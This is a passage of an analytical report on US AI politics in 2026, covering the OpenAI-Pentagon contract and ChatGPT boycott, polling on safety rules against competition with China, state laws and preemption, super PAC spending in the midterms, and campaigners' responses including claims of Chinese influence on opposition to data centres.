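The change on purchased data is probably the most important. Axios noted that the original contract, which mentioned only "private information", would have let the Pentagon use location records and browsing histories bought from data brokers. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic had sought similar guarantees in its own failed negotiations. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI within a few days part of what it had refused Anthropic.

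The new language is still open to interpretation. It prohibits only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an analyst who searched a purchased database for foreigners and found Americans might not breach it. Because the main clause begins with "consistent with applicable laws", a government lawyer could argue that it allows any surveillance the law allows. The clauses OpenAI published do not include the exclusion of intelligence agencies. The company says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" this exclusion, although Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said that the agreement bars those agencies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the surveillance language a significant improvement, but pointed out that the amendment did not address autonomous weapons.

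OpenAI's customers were only partly responsible for the amendment, because employees and legal experts were complaining at the same time. OpenAI acted within three days, long before it could have known how many subscribers it would lose, so it was probably reacting to bad publicity. King's research on boycotts found that bad publicity made companies more likely to concede. The Pentagon also had a reason to be flexible, since it had just dropped Anthropic and needed a replacement.

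OpenAI's first public reason for signing was that the military needed strong AI because potential adversaries were adopting it. This is a version of the race argument, but the company still had to renegotiate.

### Did the users come back?

ChatGPT's share of US chatbot users fell over the longer term, but the decline began months before the Pentagon deal. According to *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series from Apptopia, another app-data company, ChatGPT's share of Americans using the seven leading chatbot apps each day fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. The table shows figures from Apptopia's later briefs for the periods before and after the deal.

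| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | about 25% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 25% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost about 3.3 percentage points in March, the first month after the deal, and about the same in February. The boycott may have kept the decline going, but these figures don't show that it sped it up.

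ChatGPT's share fell partly because the American market grew 5% in March. Its number of daily users fell by only about 3% that month. By April the number was about 6% lower than in February, even though downloads had recovered enough to rise 8% in March.

Claude kept its gains, with its share rising nine points between February and April. ChatGPT's share fell by only four, so Claude must also have been attracting new users or taking them from other apps. Grok, xAI's chatbot, lost almost two points in March.

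ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that the ChatGPT app reached one billion monthly users in May, faster than any other app. But its share of the global chatbot audience across apps and the web fell below half for the first time in March, as Gemini and Claude grew.

No public figure shows how much revenue the boycott cost OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed revenue targets and that its finance chief was worried about paying for future computing. But the company had also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before the campaign began, so the boycott can't explain all of its financial problems.

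Evidence from card payments covers only Claude. Indagari, a firm that analyses the spending of about 28 million American consumers, found that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. In June, however, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cited an Indagari figure of roughly 75% growth since January. Either Claude had lost some of the new subscribers by then or the two analyses counted differently. Neither figure measures how many of these people had stopped paying for ChatGPT.

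### Advertising and other causes

Anthropic had been advertising heavily before its dispute with the Pentagon became national news. Its Super Bowl commercials in February, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT, increased Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude was 42nd in Apple's rankings before the commercials and stayed in the top ten afterward.

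Sensor Tower's data suggest that this advertising boost had faded by February 22. They show Claude climbing more than 20 places between then and the end of the month, so it cannot have been in the top ten on that date. The Pentagon dispute explains the final jump to first place much better than the advertising does. Anthropic had also released a feature for importing a user's history from another chatbot, which made switching easier.

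The effect of Brockman's donations is harder to separate from that of the deal. People on social media cited the donations as a reason for leaving ChatGPT, and QuitGPT had publicised them for weeks before the deal. Someone who deleted the app on February 28 may have been angry about both. But the donations had been public for at least a month, so they alone cannot explain why uninstalls nearly quadrupled that day.

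Google has probably contributed more to ChatGPT's long decline than Anthropic has. Gemini's American share roughly doubled between August 2025 and February 2026, partly because it is built into Android phones and Google Search.

The deal caused most of the sudden rise in uninstalls and bad reviews. It was one of several causes of Claude's growth, and it contributed little to ChatGPT's decline before March.

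### Why Google escaped

Google's classified deal in late April set weaker limits than OpenAI's but received much less public scrutiny, as Nolan reported. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge critic of the race story, called the lack of debate "disappointing".

OpenAI's deal gave its critics a simple and dramatic story. The company announced it within hours of the government blacklisting Anthropic, after Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. Google signed quietly, after two competitors had accepted similar terms. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the company seemed to hope people had moved on and that "this is the new normal".

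ChatGPT was also easy to leave. In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, the historian Rutger Bregman argued that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could switch brands on an ordinary afternoon. A ChatGPT subscriber could cancel and download Claude in minutes. MediaPost doubted that most consumers understood AI or had an alternative, but Claude's rise to the top of the App Store suggests that many found one. Gemini is much harder to avoid because Google builds it into products people use for other reasons.

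QuitGPT was badly placed to organise a boycott of Google. It was named after ChatGPT, its followers were focused on that product, and its website had suggested Google's Gemini as a substitute, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Boycott Threat After Pentagon Deal Sparks Online Backlash*. People who had followed that advice would have had to switch again less than two months later, to a company that had not signed. Anthropic was the obvious choice among the leading American developers with a popular chatbot, and the government was still fighting it in court.

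## Does the China argument persuade voters and lawmakers?

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose, most prefer safety rules to speed. Warnings about China change some minds, though usually not enough to reverse the majority's preference. Lawmakers have heard the same warnings in every big fight over AI rules since 2024, and other considerations seem to have decided most of those fights.

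### Safety rules or speed

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup poll of a nationally representative sample of American adults. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Republicans were almost as likely to favour keeping the rules (79%) as Democrats (88%).

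Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which continues the work of Eric Schmidt's national security commission. The project wants America to stay ahead of China, so it had little reason to hope for this result. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both a US lead and the rules.

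But Gallup did not name China in its question, and it asked about keeping rules, which sounds less drastic than adding them. Other pollsters have worded the choice differently. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports a poll in which the firm Change Research told voters that stricter rules might give China the lead. TIME reported one by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. On the other side of the debate, America's New Majority Project partnered with Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, on *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024).

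| Survey | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Nationally representative adults | Keep safety rules even if slower, or develop AI quickly with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | American voters | A careful approach, or being first | 75% in each party for care |
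| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | 2,000 registered voters | Limits on AI development, or development as quickly as possible | 66% to 19% for limits; after questions about China, 50% to 33% |

Swartz published no exact percentages, so the Change Research poll does not show how much mentioning China reduced support for rules. It does show that most voters still chose rules after hearing the usual China argument.

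The Gingrich poll better shows the argument's effect. After the first question, the pollsters told voters that slowing American AI could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, and asked which was the greater danger. 43% chose China and 36% chose rapid AI development. The pollsters then asked how much voters trusted the Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, and 74% said not at all. When the pollsters repeated the original question, the lead for limits had fallen from 47 points to 17. Support for speed rose from 24% to 36% among Democrats and from 19% to 35% among Republicans.

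That is a large shift, but half the voters still wanted limits after two questions designed to make them think about the Communist Party. Some of the shift may have had little to do with China. People who hear the same question twice can guess that the pollster expects a new answer, and no comparison group answered it twice without the China questions in between.

People support much stronger measures when a poll question mentions no drawbacks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on its development until someone had proved it safe. The race argument is strongest against a pause, so this support might shrink a lot in a real campaign.

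Wording also affects how much people seem to care about leading. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. 72% chose 6 or higher, which RAND called a "resounding" endorsement of the idea that America must win, though 6 is only one point above the midpoint and RAND did not ask what people would give up to lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used words instead of numbers. In its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Among Republicans, 54% chose "extremely" or "very", compared with 34% of Democrats and 26% of adults under 30.

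Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is already ahead in AI, while only 12% think the United States is. The United States has a measured lead of roughly four to eight months. Warning that safety rules would let China take the lead may do little to persuade people who think China already has it.

### Convincing, but not convincing enough

People can find an argument against regulation persuasive and still want the regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which 1,202 adults read a briefing and the best arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had reviewed. For AI that makes important decisions, between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the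 claim that caution would hurt innovation. Yet 79% wanted such AI to pass a government test before anyone could use it.

The same survey tested an argument closer to the race argument. Opponents of a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons said that if America restrained itself, enemies that did not could gain the upper hand. At least 60% of respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing, yet 74% supported it, down from 81% in 2024.

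Voters are more divided over working with other countries on AI in general. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone. Distrust of China may therefore weaken support for an international agreement more than support for a domestic testing law.

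None of these polls shows how strongly people hold their views. Someone can choose safety rules in a survey and still base their vote on the price of petrol.

### A shortage of experiments

The best way to measure a message's effect is to show it to some randomly chosen people and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. Very few experiments have done this with the China argument on AI.

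*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes the most relevant experiment. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Researchers then gave them one of three short articles or, in the control group, no article. In the first article, a national security official urged America to invest heavily and stay ahead. The second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk in support. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity.

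The article about staying ahead of China hardly changed anyone's views, but the one that quoted Musk reduced agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27%. Many people also saw no conflict between investing more in military AI and cooperating with China, since their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05).

The experiment is only weak evidence that the race argument fails. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured the effect of emphasizing the race more, not of hearing about it for the first time. Its questions were about military spending rather than safety rules, and it predates ChatGPT.

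*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer experiment, tested policies instead of messages. It randomly varied the features of proposed policies (a conjoint design) to see which ones people favoured. On average, people in seven countries preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. That suggests the Chinese public would not object to limits, although the Chinese government does not have to follow public opinion. A useful next experiment would be to describe a law like California's SB 53 to all participants and warn a random half that it could help China.

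### California vetoes one bill and signs another

In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to tell their legislators that SB 1047 would help China. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Newsom's veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and that it might hold back innovation. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks.

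The China argument may still have influenced Newsom. Technology companies and California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, pressured him, and his worry about innovation could have included a worry about foreign competitors. But most of the leading AI companies are based in California, so he had plenty of reason to protect them even without competition from China.

Exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. Talk of a race with China had grown much louder in the meantime, because DeepSeek had alarmed Washington and the White House had published its AI Action Plan. If fear of China had decided the fate of SB 1047, the new bill should have been harder to pass. The main difference was in the bill itself, which dropped SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement, drew on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened, and had Anthropic's support.

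New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Industry lobbying weakened it but did not stop it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it more like SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. The following spring, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill. By then, according to Axios, leading developers had come to like letting states go first, an approach OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls "reverse federalism".

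### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, rewrote it to pressure states through federal broadband money. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, Cruz argued that beating China had to come before regulating AI safety, because the winner's values would dominate the technology.

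On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium after a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that even a shorter moratorium would leave children and musicians unprotected. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected to states losing the power to make their own AI laws.

The lopsided vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and other supporters presumably did the same. Still, the China argument was not enough to keep a Republican majority together on a bill the president badly wanted. Blackburn and the governors could oppose the moratorium without disputing that America was racing China. They cared more about children, artists and states' rights, and a moratorium covering almost every kind of AI law threatened all three.

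In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language to block states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, where a national security argument should have been most persuasive, but congressional leaders left it out.

### Trump's order on state laws

In December 2025, after Congress failed to act, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he described America as in a race with its adversaries. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, asked the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states.

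This order is the outcome that the China argument best explains. Trump and his advisers had been making that argument all year, and he could issue the order without persuading governors or Blackburn. But Sacks and other officials also disliked state regulation for reasons unrelated to China, such as the cost to start-ups of following many different laws, so Trump might have issued it anyway.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government has to win in court, or Congress has to pass a law that overrides the state's. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, so the order evidently did not deter her.

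### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The AI industry also tried to change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer.

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Public First, a rival Anthropic-backed network that favors stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him.

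Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores said that some of the world's most powerful people had decided to "make me an example".

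The result is poor evidence that voters accepted the industry's argument. Bores had nearly twice as much super PAC money behind him as Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and also campaigned on AI safety. The seat therefore went from one likely supporter of AI regulation to another. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading the result as a simple victory for industry money.

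Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the super PACs mostly want to send a message to other candidates, so winning the seat may not have been their main aim. A politician who sees $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill. That effect would not appear in election results, and nobody can count the bills that were never written. But by September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI, so any deterrent effect was not general.

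### The November results

Leading the Future did not always tell voters that its campaigns were about AI. The network's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas (Texas Tribune, 2026). The advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI, which suggests that the network thought hostility to China would appeal to Republican voters and AI would not. Gober won his primary, but the network did not use the advertisement to ask voters to reject safety rules, so his victory is very weak evidence of whether they would.

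By autumn the industry had become cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

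Spending on safe seats can make a super PAC look much more powerful than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the two industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive general elections to be called, though most of the money came from crypto companies.

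The 2026 midterm results do not show that voters rejected the China argument. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Republicans in close races did badly whichever AI network supported them, and Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either side lost. Party evidently mattered more than a candidate's position on frontier models.

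When voters did respond to AI, they seem to have been thinking mainly about data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building them in their communities. The voters in the ballot measures were objecting to something planned nearby, and the prospect of a Chinese lead did not change their minds. Their votes are weaker evidence of their views on safety tests or incident reports.

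### Preemption after the election

Congress has still not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The proposals have become more modest since the Senate's 99–1 vote. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal framework for AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws for three years instead of the ten that the House approved in 2025. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

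The industry now looks more likely to win preemption by accepting federal rules than by warning about China. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and many want to keep state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong national ones. Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict. A deal would therefore have to include enough regulation for Democrats and still preempt enough state law to satisfy the White House, and the China argument does little to help them agree on either.

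## How campaigners answer the China argument

Campaigners answer the China argument in several ways, some of which contradict each other. The campaigns against data centres, which have had the most success, hardly discuss China. Campaigners who want to cooperate with the Chinese government on safety have had to defend themselves against accusations that they work for it.

### Calling the race a sales pitch

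One answer is that the companies have invented or exaggerated the race. Responsible Statecraft calls the race argument "a shield against regulation". It quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, as saying that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about China should not determine American rules. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a panel in the US Capitol in April 2026 that the race was an "inaccurate narrative", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

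This answer has had little visible effect on Congress. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) is among the documents of a House hearing in April 2025, but a year later Axios found that talk of a race still dominated both parties.

The answer also becomes harder to believe with every strong Chinese model, whatever Beijing intends.

### Murphy: rules as a way to win

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, accepts the goal of beating China and argues that regulation would help. After Murphy visited Silicon Valley in March 2025, an aide told Axios that companies and investors there had clearly said that everything was worth it to beat China. In an op-ed that June, Murphy called the claim that regulation would make the United States lose the race a "fraud". "I want to beat China in the race for advanced AI", he wrote, adding that winning would not justify everything.

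Senator Chris Murphy argued, according to his office's summary, that China had introduced some of the world's first AI rules between 2021 and 2023 and had still produced DeepSeek. He also argued that without rules, AI would destroy American jobs and damage American culture so badly that China could overtake a weakened United States. He later told an audience in Paris that "regulating AI isn't a gift to China" (*Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*).

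Murphy's first point is fair. His second is weaker, because AI could destroy Chinese jobs too. He says Beijing is more careful about job losses, but the Chinese rules he cites deal with ethics, data protection, safety and security, not employment.

The campaigners' answer is more convincing when it is based on security. A rule that makes developers guard their models against misuse by criminals or copying by rivals could protect the American lead. Mahmood (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee on China that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

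The Trump administration has already accepted part of this reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order lets the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. Companies take part voluntarily, but if a 30-day review is compatible with beating China, a compulsory one of the same length probably would be too.

Murphy cannot take credit for that order, but his op-ed brought him attention, including a place in *TIME100 AI 2025*, the magazine's list of influential people in AI. Perrigo (2025) noted there that Murphy's argument contradicted the positions of both OpenAI and the administration.

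### Pointing to chip sales

Critics also accuse some companies of warning about China while trying to do business there. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which warns that regulation helps China. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association representing Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, has opposed tighter chip controls, according to Transformer.

Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, made a similar complaint about the government at a September 2026 House hearing on foreign influence. She said Congress should also examine the Trump administration's handling of advanced chip exports, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026).

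The charge of hypocrisy works against people who warn of permanent defeat, but not against those who want the world to run on American technology, or against Anthropic. Even people who are being hypocritical can still be right that a particular rule would cause delay. There is little sign that the charge has changed any lawmaker's vote.

### A race that nobody can win

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, that the race to build uncontrollable AI is a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either one finishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, made the same claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their institute wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence,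 and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI have similar aims.

Senator Bernie Sanders has brought this argument into Congress. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), he wrote that a superintelligence that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem", not an American or Chinese one. Later that month he urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons (Common Dreams, *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also proposed a law that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026).

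This argument is more persuasive the more likely developers are to lose control of superintelligence. If they almost certainly would, it hardly matters which country builds it first. If the risk is 5%, someone who greatly fears a Chinese dictatorship armed with superintelligence might prefer to take the risk and build it first. Rendall and colleagues offer an argument that works at lower risk. They point out that the United States might lose the race anyway, and that racing encourages both sides to neglect safety, which makes losing control more likely.

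Campaigners ask for a verified agreement because the obvious objection is that China would cheat, but the tools for checking compliance are still immature.

In May 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed planned talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risks. He wanted scientists from the two countries to share technical information and agree on "AI redlines", according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He had hosted American and Chinese scientists less than two weeks earlier, but there is no evidence that his event led to the talks. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) found caution on his own side, with likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding the question of a pause.

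### Conservatives and a retired admiral

A campaign is harder to call unpatriotic when some of its supporters are conservatives or former military leaders. Tegmark jokes about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", a reference to Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that both men thought unchecked AI was dangerous and Washington too slow to act. Bannon had already signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking post in the American armed forces.

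Brendan Steinhauser's group, the Alliance for Secure AI, tells conservative audiences that safety and competition both matter. He told Axios that the Chinese Communist Party was "our adversary" and that Washington had to negotiate "from a position of strength".

Trump and Johnson rejected a slowdown in September 2026 despite these supporters. Conservatives have been more effective on narrower questions, as when Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. It is unknown whether a retired admiral persuades sceptical voters better than a scientist.

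### Children, electricity bills and local votes

Many campaigners have moved to issues where competition with China seems less relevant. Speaking about chatbots that harm young people, Tegmark told the Capitol panel that it made no sense to "legalize this kind of evil for profit because China". This is a good answer, because a company can protect children from a chatbot without slowing work on its next model.

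Opponents of data centres have won more than any other group of campaigners. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), which is hostile to these opponents, counted at least 54 local moratoriums by mid-May. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month freeze on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the midterms. The AI Now Institute, which had spent years disputing the story of an AI race with China, published a guide in December 2025 to using state and local policy against data centres.

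Residents mostly object to data centres because of higher electricity bills, water use and noise. But the argument about racing China is strong here, since computing power is one of America's main advantages. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres in March 2026, which Sanders's office said was meant to "slow down the development of AI", according to Fox News (2026). Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill because of China, with Warner calling it "idiocy" and Fetterman calling it "China First".

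Blocking a data centre also doesn't make a model safer. The company may build elsewhere, and nobody gains the right to inspect its tests.

### Answers that conflict

A campaigner who says that rules will help America beat China cannot easily deny that there is a race. Murphy wants Americans to win it, while Xue wants them to stop calling AI a race. Talk of winning has also caused problems in China, where a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the White House plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people there to argue for safety rules, Transformer reports.

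Chips are even more divisive. Attacking companies for selling chips to China in effect means asking for tighter controls, which Beijing sees as containment, and this makes a treaty harder to negotiate. The Bitcoin Policy Institute notes that Xue, a scientist who is willing to appear with American campaigners, has criticised the chip controls on Chinese state television. Some of those campaigners support the controls.

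A moratorium on data centres also conflicts with any plan to regulate AI while staying ahead of China, because it would reduce America's advantage in computing power. If Amodei is right, a smaller lead leaves less time for safety work.

Other answers are more compatible than they seem. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, it would give up little by agreeing not to build it. Competing countries can also agree to a treaty, as Reagan and Gorbachev showed. Sanders made this point in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), and Xue proposed "safe zones" for cooperation within a wider rivalry. The difficulty is political, because it is hard for one campaign to call for both beating China and working with it.

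### Sanders and the Chinese scientists

Sanders held his panel on AI's "existential threat" on April 29, 2026. Tegmark and David Krueger, another AI researcher, took part with Xue and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The two Chinese scientists joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

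Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as quoted by Domino Theory. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, said Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was milder, telling Fox News that Americans should ask about child safety and lost jobs, but without partnering with the Communist Party. The head of the American Edge Project claimed that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres.

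Xue and Zeng have official ties. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council, and Chinese state media often feature both men. These ties are relevant when weighing Xue's claim that there is no race. They are also a reason to talk to both men, because an agreement would need people the Chinese government listens to.

Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together. His critics offered no evidence that he had taken money or instructions from Beijing. He had announced his data-centre bill five weeks before the panel, so the panel cannot have inspired it.

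### The evidence of Chinese influence

In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency, called the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign". Sam Lyman, formerly Bessent's chief speechwriter, wrote its report. He pointed to hostile coverage in Chinese state media, to groups that receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, and to foundations set up by Swiss and British billionaires.

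The state media coverage is real and public, and The New York Times had also connected Singham's network to Chinese propaganda in 2023. But the attempts to connect Swiss and British money to Beijing are strained. The report is also careless in places. It says Xue gave an interview to Chinese state television less than three months before the Sanders panel, but by its own dates the gap was 14 months.

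Evidence of covert activity came later. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit from discrediting their opponents, so its finding that the posts had little effect is more believable.

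According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), the social network X identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in August, and about 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about American AI and energy policy.

Lyman made larger claims at the September hearing, saying that Singham's network had affected 21 campaigns in 14 states and contributed to delays or reductions in about $23.6 billion of planned investment. "Contributed to" is vague, and residents might have stopped the same projects without help. Lyman also told lawmakers that Americans had "genuine concerns" about data centres and that not every opponent belonged to a foreign campaign.

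Others who examined the evidence found little sign of Chinese influence. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR "we haven't found much" (Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). He could not rule out secret payments to influencers but thought China had no need to make them. Masley accepts in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026) that groups close to Singham's network helped block projects in one or two places, but thinks ordinary local anger mattered far more.

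Some accusations were baseless. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who is backing a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that a political consultancy and a nonprofit there, Alliance for a Better Utah, were Chinese "cells". Both denied it. O'Leary's side had spoken of millions of dollars from the Communist Party, but NPR found that the nonprofit's revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had been for a decade. The nonprofit mocked the claim in a fundraising video. O'Leary later agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its planned size.

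The industry has also tried to influence opinion quietly. Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, pays influencers to praise AI and stoke fears about China, according to a WIRED report that Domino Theory cites.

### From accusation to investigation

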